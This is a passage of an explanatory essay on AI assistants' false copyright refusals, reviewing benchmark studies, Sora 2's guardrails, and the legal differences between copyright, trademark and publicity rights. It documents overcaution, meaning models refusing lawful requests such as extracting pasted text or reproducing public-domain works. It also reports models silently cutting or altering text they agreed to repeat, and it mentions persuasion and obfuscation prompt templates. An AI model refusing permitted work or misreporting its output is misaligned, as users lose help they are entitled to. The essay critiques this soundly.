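A model that has learned to refuse when it sees a book title, the word "verbatim" or a copyright notice may do so wherever the passage came from. In a few cases, Mueller and colleagues saw a better response from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna, which asked the user to paste in the text. This replaces the riskiest source, the model's memory, with the safest, text the user supplies, provided that the model then does what the user asked.

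### Copyright notices in pasted text

In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle protected text in a prompt. They took passages of 100, 500 and 1,000 words from 40 sources (books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation). Each passage appeared with its original copyright notice, with a plain "All Rights Reserved", or with no notice. They asked six models to repeat, extract part of, paraphrase or translate each passage, and worded each request in many ways. This produced 43,200 prompts. GPT-4 classified each answer as a refusal or not, and agreed with human judgement in 98% of a sample of 200.

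The models were current in 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. They refused these shares of the requests:

| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.2% | 12.0% | 13.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
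| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The notices made little difference to five of the six models. GPT-4 Turbo copied less when given "All Rights Reserved", and slightly less still when given the original notice.

Xu and colleagues conclude that most models fail to respect copyright consistently. They say that they are not limiting themselves to a strict legal analysis and that the four tasks are only "potentially" infringing. But they counted every refusal as a success, even though whether a refusal was right depends a great deal on the task.

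Extraction is the clearest case. A typical prompt asked for the first sentence of the pasted paragraph. In one example, the model answered "Tea braced between her knees", and the researchers labelled the answer a copyright violation. Giving a user five words from a paragraph she has just supplied seems to harm no one, so declining would almost always be a false refusal.

Repeating a passage the user already has is less useful, though she may want a clean copy of a badly scanned page. The model technically makes a new copy, so there is some room for legal argument if the passage is long. But the user gets no text she didn't already have, and a refusal protects very little.

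Paraphrase and translation are harder to judge. Someone could have an assistant translate a novel page by page to produce an unlicensed edition, and a news site could use close paraphrase to republish a rival's article. But a critic may need one paragraph of a Portuguese review in English, or a student may want a difficult page in simpler words. Both have good arguments that their use is lawful. GPT-4 Turbo never refused to paraphrase but refused more than half the requests to repeat text, which is nearly the reverse of the legal risk.

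Some of the "copyrighted" passages were also free to reuse. One came from the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, which is under a Creative Commons licence according to the notice on the page. Several others came from open-source projects, which commonly allow copying of their documentation. Refusing to repeat the TensorFlow passage on copyright grounds would be a false refusal, but it would have counted as respect for copyright in the study.

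The researchers illustrate their concern with a model that declined to recite a protected text from memory but worked on it once it was in the prompt. The concern is reasonable for pages found by search, because the user may never have had access to the text. But when the user has pasted the text, a model should work on it even if it would decline to recite it from memory. The study counts both cases as "context", so it can't distinguish them.

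The paper also shows that a safeguard can easily block a critic. The researchers reduced copying by adding the word "copyrighted" to requests and by warning GPT-4 Turbo not to follow instructions if the input contained copyrighted content. Repeating the warning ten times reduced copying further. In an example with ten warnings, the model refused to extract the first sentence of a paragraph, which the researchers list as compliance. Nearly all modern writing is under copyright, so a model that obeyed the warning literally could not discuss a pasted newspaper column.

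### The same tasks with pictures

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (December 2025), by a different team of Xu and colleagues, gave models the same four tasks with the text in an image. The models included a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 from early 2025, both since replaced.

Even without a copyright notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of requests to repeat the text and 95% of requests to translate it. It also refused 53% of requests to extract a single sentence, which were the easiest to justify, but only 8% of requests to paraphrase. Claude 3.7 refused 22% of requests to repeat the text and less than 3% of requests for each of the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 refused almost no requests.

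The researchers consider GPT-4o the most compliant model they tested, and they cite the rule about respecting creators in OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec. But in the same document, OpenAI told assistants never to refuse to translate or summarise text the user supplied. If a photographed page counts as supplied text, GPT-4o's refusals to translate went against this instruction.

CopyGuard, a copyright safeguard, raised GPT-4o's refusal rate for extraction requests from 53% to 83%. It prompts a model to judge the risk of each request and suggest a safer one. In one of the examples it works from, a request to translate a paragraph into French becomes a request for "a culturally relevant interpretation" or a short summary. Neither helps a critic who needs to know what the paragraph says before criticising it.

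The researchers also checked for false refusals. They treated summary and comment as lawful, and CopyGuard caused no refusals across 80 requests for summaries, comments, background information or the author's name. But the detailed results cover only LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small model that refused just 5% of the supposedly infringing requests without CopyGuard. Zero refusals in 80 attempts is also consistent with a true refusal rate of nearly 4%. None of the four kinds of request required a quotation, so we can't tell from this test whether CopyGuard would let a critic quote a line and discuss it.

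### When the text is from Wikipedia

In an October 2025 study by Dai and colleagues, GPT models cited copyright when refusing to repeat Wikipedia pages. The researchers called this "overly cautious" because Wikipedia's licences permit copying with attribution.

Models don't usually credit the source when they reproduce text. Under Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence, anyone who shares a page must give credit and link to the licence, and anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence. An assistant could meet the first condition by adding a line that names the article and links to the licence. If it forgot, adding the credit would be a better correction than refusing to reproduce the text.

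The prompt was "repeat after me:" followed by the page, so a model would have had to recognise the text as Wikipedia's to know that the licence applied. That may excuse a mistaken belief about the licence, but the refusal still wasn't useful, because the researchers already had the full text.

Dai and colleagues group these answers with others that cited legal risk, such as a refusal to repeat a page on the "Weinstein effect" because its allegations might be defamatory. They link these answers to "collateral censorship", in which a company that carries other people's words suppresses lawful ones to avoid liability. The term fits copyright because a developer that fears a lawsuit over a novel may end up with a model that also refuses to repeat lawful text, such as an encyclopedia entry.

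They also found that some models left text out less openly. Some agreed to repeat the full text but stopped partway, and others replaced or removed passages. This can do a critic more harm than a plain refusal. If she pastes in a violent scene and works from the copy that comes back, she may analyse a version the author never wrote.

### Six lines of a poem

Elizabeth Bishop's "One Art" (1976) is a 19-line poem still under copyright in the United States and Europe. It begins by claiming that people can learn to lose things and ends with the loss of someone the speaker loves. Suppose a critic asks an assistant for a close reading of the first two lines and the last four, without pasting them in.

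A full refusal gives no help to someone writing an essay about a poem. If the assistant adds that copyright forbids quoting the poem, the writer may believe it and cut lawful quotations from the essay.

A critic who asks an assistant for a close reading of Elizabeth Bishop's "One Art" probably knows already that the speaker calls loss bearable and then struggles to believe it, so an accurate summary would add little. The evidence is in small changes of wording. The art of losing "isn't hard" to master at the start, but it is "not too hard" by the end. In the last line, Bishop interrupts herself with "(Write it!)", as if she had to force the final word onto the page. The critic needs to quote these words to show her readers how the speaker's confidence weakens.

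A short quotation with analysis gives her what she needs. Most of the argument depends on those three phrases, which total seven words. The assistant could also reasonably print all six lines, about 50 words, because the line breaks may matter to a close reading. Six lines are a large share of the poem, nearly a third, but each is under discussion, and few people would treat the result as a replacement for Bishop's book. Quoting them is probably fair use, and it fits the European exception well if the answer is mainly analysis.

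The weakness of this answer is that it relies on the model's memory. If the model recalled the later phrase as "isn't too hard", the critic would base her argument on a word Bishop didn't write there. The assistant should tell her to check the lines against a printed copy. If it can search, it can link to a licensed copy instead of one of the many unofficial ones.

For this request, the assistant can properly leave out the rest of the poem as long as it supplies the six lines she asked about. The other 13 would save her from looking them up and show her how the refrain changes in the middle stanzas, but they wouldn't support any point in the answer. A complete free copy also competes with the editions and websites that pay to print the poem. On the looser interpretation of European law, an assistant might justify quoting all 19 lines in an analysis that discussed all of them.

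If she pastes in the six lines herself, the assistant no longer has to rely on its memory or give her any text she doesn't have. It can quote any word of them while explaining how the ending works, and a copyright refusal would plainly be false.

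## How do refusals confuse copyright with trademark and publicity rights?

Copyright doesn't cover names, so a novelist who asks for a scene in which a detective drinks a Coca-Cola doesn't raise a copyright question. An assistant that declines because Coca-Cola is "copyrighted" has probably confused copyright with trademark. Citing copyright to decline a sketch about a senator would be a similar mistake, since nobody holds a copyright in a senator's name or face. There appears to be no published count of how often assistants make these mistakes.

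### What each right covers

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance?" in a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had a licence from the song's copyright owner, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue because the advertisers had deliberately imitated her well-known voice to sell a product. The licence covered the song but not Midler's identity, which the right of publicity protects.

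If another carmaker put Ford's blue oval on its cars, Ford could sue under trademark law. A trademark is a sign, such as a name, logo or bottle shape, that identifies who made a product. In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a typical infringement case depends on whether someone's use of the sign is likely to confuse people. The owner of a famous trademark can also sue for dilution, for example when a use harms the mark's reputation.

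| | Copyright | Trademark | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Original expression, such as a novel, song or drawing | Signs that tell buyers who made a product | A person's identity, including name, face and voice |
| How long it lasts in the US | Usually the author's life plus 70 years, or 95 years from publication for older works | As long as the owner keeps using the sign in trade | For life, and in some states for decades afterwards |
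| What breaches it | Copying or adapting a work without permission or a legal exception | Mainly a use likely to confuse buyers about who made something | Mainly using someone's identity to advertise or sell without consent |
| Requests it affects | Full lyrics, long extracts, some sequels | A logo or brand name for the user's own goods | A fake celebrity endorsement, merchandise with an actor's face |

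Publicity rights vary the most from place to place. California protects a person's identity for 70 years after death and New York for 40. The United States had no federal publicity law as of October 2025, according to Vitrina's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Agents Applaud Fixes to Open AI's Sora 2*. Britain has no general right of publicity, but in 2015 Rihanna won a case there against the clothing chain Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with a photograph of her on it. The photographer had given permission, but buyers might have thought that Rihanna had approved the shirt.

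### Copyright as a catch-all

Sen Sharma and colleagues trained small open models to avoid infringement and published several sample responses they call "copyright cautious". In one, a user asks the model to rework Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speech as a rallying cry for a fictional sports team, with new characters and a new setting. The model declines on the grounds that this would be a derivative work. The speech probably is under copyright, since Obama gave it as a candidate, not as part of a federal job. But the slogan is too short for copyright to protect, and hope and perseverance are ideas that anyone may use.

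The model's refusal also includes the objection that people might associate the speech with a product or organisation. That concern is about false endorsement, which falls under trademark or publicity law. The model then writes a rallying speech anyway, including a line that closely follows John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech about going to the moon.

In another example, a user wants a new song with a mysterious story like the one in "Billie Jean". The model cites copyright and advises against marketing the song in ways that might "lead to confusion among audiences". Confusion is the central question in most trademark cases, but a copyright owner doesn't have to prove it. In a further example, about business software, the model mixes up copyright and trade secrets.

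Developers' rules and everyday language may both encourage this confusion, though these explanations are guesses. Under OpenAI's rule on creators, its models must respect "intellectual property rights", a term that normally includes trademarks and patents as well as copyright. A rater can mark an answer as breaking that rule without deciding which right is at stake, and training on such judgements would do little to teach a model the difference. People also commonly call anything a company owns "copyrighted", so a model would have picked up this usage from ordinary writing even without the rule.

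### Brands in stories and songs

Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* (1986) is about two fictional Italian dancers who made their living imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued, claiming that the title falsely suggested her involvement and violated her right of publicity. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, traces the "Rogers test" for trademarks to the dispute over this title. Under the test, a trademark owner can't stop someone from using the mark in an expressive work unless the use has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content.

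Courts later applied the test to the song "Barbie Girl", which Mattel, the maker of Barbie dolls, had tried to block. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan compared it with Janis Joplin's song about wanting a Mercedes-Benz, saying nobody thought the singer and the carmaker had "entered into a joint venture".

Kagan made that comparison in the case that narrowed the test. VIP Products sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. The toy's label replaced the whiskey's name with "Bad Spaniels" and "Old No. 7 Brand Tennessee Sour Mash Whiskey" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". In June 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Rogers test doesn't apply when someone uses a trademark to identify the source of their own goods. VIP had conceded that it used the Bad Spaniels name and design that way. The joke could still help VIP under the ordinary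 test, because buyers who recognise a parody are less likely to be confused. Back in the trial court in 2025, VIP won on confusion but lost on dilution, because the toy associated the whiskey with dog excrement.

*Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the Supreme Court's decision left existing protection for expressive works intact. That is correct, but the Court also declined to say whether the Rogers test was correct. Even without the test, Coca-Cola would struggle to show that readers think it published a detective novel because the detective drinks a Coke. The novelist would need trademark advice if she wanted to sell her own cola under a similar name.

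The celebrity-video company Cameo sued OpenAI for giving the name "cameo" to a feature of its video generator, Sora, that let users appear in videos. In February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee prohibited OpenAI from using the name while the suit continues because Cameo was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI had used the word to name its own service, which a user doesn't do by asking for a story in which someone orders a birthday greeting from Cameo.

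### Stories and satire about real people

Olivia de Havilland sued over the way the television series *Feud* portrayed her, and in 2018 a California appeals court ruled against her. The court wrote that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history", whether she is a film star or unknown.

Merchandise is riskier. In 2001, California's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts bearing his realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. Two years later, it ruled for the publisher of a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains. The comic had changed the musicians into something new, while the T-shirts' appeal came mostly from the comedians' likenesses.

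American law protects even very crude satire. In 1983, *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having drunken sex with his mother. The Supreme Court unanimously held in 1988 that Falwell couldn't recover damages for emotional distress, since readers could not reasonably have taken the advertisement as fact. Copyright gives an assistant no reason to refuse a mock interview with a senator, unless the interview would copy a long stretch of somebody's text. The assistant might have other reasons for caution, such as the risk that readers could mistake invented quotations for real ones or that a false accusation could be defamatory.

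Realistic video and audio need more care than text. Since 2025, California has generally required consent for a digital replica of a dead performer, even in a film, with exceptions that include satire and parody. The boundary between copyright and publicity rights may also change in Europe, where the Danish government proposed in 2025 to add protection against realistic imitations of people to the country's Copyright Act. Under such a law, an assistant that declined to make a fake video of a politician might be correct to cite copyright.

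### The 1928 Mickey Mouse

*Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 film that introduced most audiences to Mickey Mouse, lost its American copyright on 1 January 2024. Anyone in the United States may now copy the film or write new stories about the version of Mickey that appears in it. Like Sherlock Holmes, the character is entering the public domain in stages. Mickey first wore gloves in a 1929 film, so they entered the public domain in 2025. His sorcerer's apprentice version from *Fantasia* (1940) will stay under copyright until the end of 2035.

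Unlike copyrights, Disney's trademarks have no fixed end date. The company uses a clip from *Steamboat Willie* as the logo of its animation studio, and in July 2025 it sued a Hong Kong jewellery seller for trademark infringement over a range that included a "Mickey 1928 Collection".

Disney probably can't use trademark law to keep controlling the film, however, because of *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright in a 1949 television series about the Second World War expire. Dastar copied the series, edited it and sold it as its own without crediting the makers. Fox argued that this misled buyers about the videos' origin. The Supreme Court held that "origin" meant the company that produced the tapes on sale, not whoever created the footage. It wrote that ruling otherwise would create "a species of mutant copyright law", which would never expire.

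*Dastar* doesn't settle every question about Mickey, because Dastar had left Fox's name off its videos, whereas a new Mickey cartoon has to show a character that is also a trademark. The film-maker can reduce the risk by making clear that Disney wasn't involved.

Suppose an American user makes four requests about Mickey Mouse. She asks for a short story about the 1928 mouse and his steamboat, a drawing of that mouse, a drawing of Mickey as the sorcerer's apprentice, and a logo for her new nursery school. The story is lawful. The first drawing is also lawful if the image generator keeps to the 1928 design. That may be difficult, because its training data probably included far more pictures of the modern Mickey. The sorcerer drawing is the only request that an assistant could fairly decline by saying "Mickey Mouse is copyrighted." The logo is a trademark problem even if it copies the 1928 design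 exactly, because parents might think that Disney runs or sponsors the school.

### Sora 2 and "third-party content"

OpenAI launched Sora 2 and its app on 30 September 2025. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) reports that copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want their work to appear, and could do so only by asking OpenAI to block particular characters or by flagging particular videos. Real people, however, had to opt in before others could use their likeness.

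Users were soon making videos of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, grilling Pikachus. A few days after the launch, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". Owners would be able to specify how people could use a character, or forbid its use.

404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*, published eight days after the launch, reports that Sora 2 refused to show Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh, or Dracula hanging out in Paris. For Dracula, the app cited "similarity to third-party content". Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897 and died in 1912, so the character is free to use. The original Pooh book, from 1926, had been in the American public domain since 2022. OpenAI first released the app only in the United States and Canada, so longer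 European copyright terms are a poor explanation for the blocks.

There may have been a better reason for the refusals. A video generator asked for Pooh could easily produce Disney's later version. A Dracula with the face of Bela Lugosi, who played him in a 1931 film, could raise questions about that film's copyright and about Lugosi's likeness. (His heirs sued Universal Pictures over merchandise showing him as Dracula and lost in 1979. California later made publicity rights inheritable.) The phrase "third-party content" is vague enough to cover all of these problems, so the user couldn't tell what to change. These tests came from one news outlet in one week and can't show how often Sora 2 blocked lawful requests.

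Altman's plan to treat characters like faces also had a drawback for users, because owners who can forbid every use of a character can forbid lawful uses too. It makes sense to require consent before putting a real person's face and voice into a realistic video, but copyright law lets people make a parody without the owner's permission.

Some requests did involve both copyright and publicity rights. The actor Bryan Cranston complained that users had made videos of him despite the opt-in rule, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. Gizmodo explains that users only had to ask for Walter White, his character in *Breaking Bad*. A studio owns the character, but the face is Cranston's, so users would have needed permission from both. Disney's December 2025 agreement to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI separated these rights by excluding actors'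 faces and voices. VentureBeat relays a report that the deal has since been cancelled.

OpenAI gave a clearer reason when it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025, after his estate complained about "disrespectful" ones. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but argued that public figures and their families should control how others use their likeness. OpenAI could have cited copyright, since King's "I Have a Dream" speech is still protected, but that would have hidden the real dispute over how much control a historical figure's family should have.

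By March 2026, Sora blocked public figures who hadn't agreed to appear, but users could upload photographs of other people after confirming that they had consent. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), Sora also blocked music "that imitates living artists or existing works". Imitating an existing song may infringe copyright. Imitating a living singer may involve her publicity rights, as in Midler's case, or only her style, which is generally free to copy. A user whose song was blocked would not have known whether the problem was copyright, publicity rights or style.

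The blocks are evidence about a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI published those rules on 23 March and announced the next day that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus, not to copyright. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September 2026 as the API's closing date.

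### Why the stated reason matters

A novelist who believes that brand names are copyrighted may replace every Coke in her manuscript with "a soft drink". Confusing trademark with copyright can also make people too confident. If an assistant tells a shopkeeper that copyright is the only obstacle to using Mickey Mouse, he may learn that *Steamboat Willie* is in the public domain and print the mouse on his shop sign without considering trademark.

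The user also can't fix a problem that the assistant hasn't named. Suppose someone asks for a satirical video of a senator, and the developer's concern is that viewers might think it's real. If the assistant cites copyright, the user may remove a quotation from the script or argue about fair use, neither of which makes the video less deceptive. The user could suggest a cartoon instead if the assistant explained the concern.

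Wrong labels also distort research. Suppose a tester sends an assistant 1,000 lawful requests and finds 60 refusals that mention copyright, of which 25 concern a celebrity's face or a company's logo. The rate is 6% if she counts every refusal that mentions copyright, but 3.5% if she counts only those involving a work that is or was copyrighted. If another 20 refusals concerned old characters such as Dracula but mentioned only "third-party content", the second figure rises to 5.5%. Either method can be useful, but readers need to know which one she used before they can compare her result with others.

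Broad test categories cause the same difficulty. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open models in ten languages by government AI institutes. The test included 100 prompts under the single heading "Intellectual Property Violations", and the models' safeguards were strongest in that category. The institutes' example of a violation was plagiarism, which isn't a breach of any of these three rights. A student who hands in a chapter of Dickens as his own plagiarises it without infringing anyone's copyright.

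## How are false copyright refusals measured?

To measure false copyright refusals, a tester sends an assistant two sets of requests. The first contains requests it should refuse, such as one for a whole chapter of a recent bestseller. The second contains control prompts, which are lawful requests that closely resemble those in the first. If the assistant refuses 90% of the first set and 5% of the controls, it can mostly tell the two kinds of request apart. If it refuses 90% of both, it is probably reacting to something they have in common.

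### Choosing control prompts

Ideally, a control prompt differs from its partner only in legal status. The wording should be identical, which is easy to arrange, because a single word can set off a refusal, as "lyrics" may have done when Liu and colleagues compared songs with poems. The works should also be about equally famous. A model has usually seen a famous book's text many times in training, but it may fail to recite an obscure book because it doesn't remember the text. The requests should ask for similar amounts of text, since assistants sometimes refuse because of length.

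Age is harder to match because copyright expires over time, so a model can pass many tests just by recognising classics. Tests can avoid this problem by using American books from before 1964, many of which lost their copyright because nobody renewed it. One novel from 1955 may be free to copy in the United States while another from the same year is protected until the end of 2050. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes a list of about 500,000 books that its compilers believe to be in the public domain. They estimate that a language model's mistakes in reading the records would cause only 0.09% of works to be wrongly classified as public domain, if its errors in titles and registration numbers are independent.

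Owners had more reason to renew copyrights on books that still sold, so books whose copyrights weren't renewed are probably more obscure. A tester could pair each of these with an equally obscure book whose copyright was renewed, then paste in a page of each and ask the model to repeat it.

Control prompts can also be too easy. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked for false copyright refusals with 30 harmless prompts unrelated to copyright. An assistant could answer all 30 and still refuse every request for a poem that is out of copyright.

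Some benchmarks use public-domain books as stand-ins for protected ones. *CopyShield* (2026) uses five public-domain novels this way because anyone can freely publish the texts with the benchmark. Its researchers trained two small models to memorise the novels and tested ways to stop them reciting the text. This is a reasonable test of a safeguard's strength, but a safeguard succeeds by withholding public-domain text, so the same novels can't also serve as controls for false refusals.

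### What a copying score leaves out

Many copyright tests measure only how much protected text a model reproduces. A low score may mean that the model refused, but it may also mean that the model had forgotten the text, never learned it, or invented a passage instead.

An assistant that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test for copying. Tests for biased language have a similar problem. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found that a tool based on a list of biased words rated most refusals as clean. Including refusals in the scores made the group that the model refused more often look less badly treated.

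Measuring copying from public-domain books as well only partly solves the problem. *RECAP* (2025), a study of extracting memorised books, reports an average score of only 0.133 for public-domain works in one set of results, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap with the original. It attributes the low score to training against word-for-word copying, which is plausible but hard to confirm from the score alone. A tester could check the model's memory separately by showing it the real next sentence of a book among three invented ones. If the model reliably picks the real one but won't continue the passage, forgetting is unlikely to be the reason.

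### The 40-book experiment

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues compared protected and public-domain books using models that were current that January. They took 20 protected books from a list of all-time bestsellers, choosing only books originally written in English because translations vary too much for text matching. The 20 public-domain books came from the same list and from popular downloads at Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library. The protected books range from *The Hobbit* to *The Da Vinci Code*, and the public-domain ones from *Pride and Prejudice* to *The Great Gatsby*. The books in both groups are famous, but every public-domain book is older than every protected one.

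The researchers wrote 29 prompt templates in five categories:

| Category | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13 | Asks for the full first chapter |
| Text-based | 5 | Gives the first sentence and asks for the next ten |
| Specific | 3 | Asks for the passage that introduces a named character |
| Obfuscation | 5 | Asks for the opening with every "a" changed to 4 |
| Convincing | 3 | Tells the model to pretend that the year is 2090 |

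The researchers left out combinations that made no sense, such as asking when a character first appears in a book that has no characters, which left 1,147 prompts. They sent each one 30 times to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Alpaca, Vicuna and Luminous, and 25 times to OpenGPT-X. They then searched the answers for passages from the books and counted only matches longer than 160 characters, or roughly 30 words.

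This threshold comes from German platform law. The experiment uses it as a convention, since the law doesn't declare longer extracts unlawful. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that benchmark results in general can signal possible infringement but don't establish it, because they can't fully account for defences such as fair use.

A match above the 160-character threshold is also good evidence that the model memorised the passage, because earlier researchers found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters in newspaper articles.

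For each set of books, the researchers calculated a significant reproduction rate (SRR):

SRR = total characters in matches longer than 160 characters / number of books.

To compare the two sets, they divided one rate by the other. They called the result the copyright discrimination ratio (CDR):

CDR = SRR on protected books / SRR on public-domain books.

A CDR of 1 means that the model reproduced as much protected text as public-domain text, and a lower CDR means that it reproduced relatively less protected text. GPT-4 reproduced an average of 774.5 characters per protected book and 33,034.1 per public-domain book, so its CDR was about 0.023. GPT-3.5 reproduced 61.5 and 2,716.0 characters, which also gives about 0.023. The two models were equally good at distinguishing protected books from public-domain ones by this measure, although GPT-4 reproduced about twelve times as much public-domain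 text.

### How the ratio can hide refusals

CDR stays the same if a model reproduces proportionally less of both protected and public-domain text. Suppose GPT-4 had refused a random 11 of every 12 requests it fulfilled. Its rates would have fallen to about 65 characters per protected book and 2,753 per public-domain book, very close to GPT-3.5's actual figures. Its CDR would still have been 0.023, even though users would have lost nearly all the public-domain text.

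Mueller and colleagues used the ratio and also labelled a sample of the answers by hand. In the table below, the refusal columns combine refusals that cited copyright with those that gave another reason or none.

| Model | CDR | Refused, protected books | Refused, public-domain books | Over 160 characters of public-domain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.023 | 73.6% | 19.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.023 | 96.0% | 91.1% | 4.7% |
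| Alpaca | 0.022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Luminous | 0.028 | 35.7% | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.151 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama 2 | 0.367 | 44.1% | 11.5% | 17.8% |
| OpenGPT-X | n/a | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The first four models have similar ratios but behaved differently. GPT-4 refused mostly where the researchers thought it should, while GPT-3.5 refused almost everything. Alpaca had the lowest ratio but never refused, so its score can't reflect well-judged refusals. The researchers think this small model had memorised little except very popular public-domain texts. Luminous refused about a third of the requests for each kind of book. OpenGPT-X reproduced no long passages from public-domain books, so calculating its ratio would require dividing by zero.

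Even a model with no copyright safeguards would probably have a ratio below 1, because the web has far more copies of *Frankenstein* than of *The Da Vinci Code*. The researchers acknowledge this and use the ratio only to compare models. But those comparisons also need care, because models differ in how much they memorise and from which books, as Alpaca shows.

The ratio is especially misleading as a measure of progress. Between June and November 2023, GPT-3.5's CDR improved from 0.114 to 0.023 and GPT-4's from 0.143 to 0.023, so a developer that tracked only CDR would have counted both updates as successes. GPT-4 reproduced 77% less protected text and 42% more public-domain text, which is what a user would want. GPT-3.5 reproduced 98% less protected text, but also 89% less public-domain text.

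### Reading the false positive ranges

Mueller and colleagues report false positive rates as ranges, such as 35% to 91% for GPT-3.5, because some refusals didn't cite copyright. The ranges don't reflect sampling error.

GPT-4's range was only 18% to 19%, because 17.6% of its labelled answers about public-domain books were refusals that cited copyright and 1.4% were other refusals. GPT-3.5 refused without giving a reason much more often. When asked for the last chapter of *The Hobbit*, for example, it said, "Sorry, but I can't do that," and offered a summary. The researchers correctly labelled this an unexplained refusal.

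Both ranges leave out disguised refusals. Another 4.3% of GPT-4's answers about public-domain books were summaries or similar material, and 4.8% contained invented text. Counting all of these as refusals would raise its rate to about 28%, which would be too high because GPT-4 probably invented some of the text when it couldn't reproduce the original.

The rates also don't show how often ordinary users met a false refusal, partly because eight of the 29 templates tried to trick or persuade the model. One asked it to change the characters' names "to avoid any copyright issues", and another said the model needn't worry about copyright because the text was for scientific purposes. When the book is *Pride and Prejudice*, wording like that wrongly implies the text is protected, and may have caused some refusals.

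### How scoring goes wrong

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many researchers search for phrases such as "I can't" or "I apologize". These searches wrongly count some answers that only mention refusing. When Mueller and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its longest quotation from *The Catcher in the Rye*, it wrote that it couldn't give "extremely long excerpts" and then printed 473 characters of the novel. A search for "can't" would record that answer as a refusal. Mueller's team labelled it a long match because their rule was to use the most specific label that applied.

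A phrase search also misses responses that evade a request without openly refusing it. If a user asks for a sonnet by Keats and gets a paragraph about its themes instead, the search misses the evasion because the response contains no apology.

These errors can distort a comparison between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. A search for refusal phrases at the start of each answer put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% and Claude Opus 5's at 7.0%. When two judge models from other developers read the answers, and a refusal counted only if both agreed, the rates were 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini was nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5 by the phrase search, but less than twice as likely by the judges' labels. The results differed because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal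 phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to refuse in a more conversational way.

Kashif and colleagues show that a trivial detail can change a result. They searched the answers of three small models for phrases such as "I can't" and also flagged any answer shorter than 50 characters. In one set of 360 answers, the search flagged 67, of which 63 were real refusals. The other four were full answers that used one of the phrases partway through.

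In a second set, the original search missed 20 refusals because it didn't recognise the curly apostrophe they contained. All 20 were Llama 3.1's responses to prompts about North Koreans. Counting them raised Llama's refusal rate for these prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for prompts about Americans.

The audit wasn't about copyright, one person did all the manual checking, and the largest model had only eight billion parameters. The researchers also didn't hand-check a random sample of the answers their search passed over, although a search for other refusal phrases found no more refusals. But any test that used this method would have the same apostrophe problem. If the problem mostly affected refusals involving old books, a tester might wrongly conclude that a model could tell old books from new ones.

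Judge models avoid the apostrophe problem but make other mistakes. In the multilingual government test that Vij and colleagues describe, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. They disagreed most often when a model gave a warning but then supplied the harmful material anyway, and the judge accepted the answer. The Canadian team also found the judge too confident about whether a text was fictional, for example when a tested model might have made up an unfamiliar poem. That would be a serious weakness in a copyright test, where an invented poem can be mistaken for a real one.

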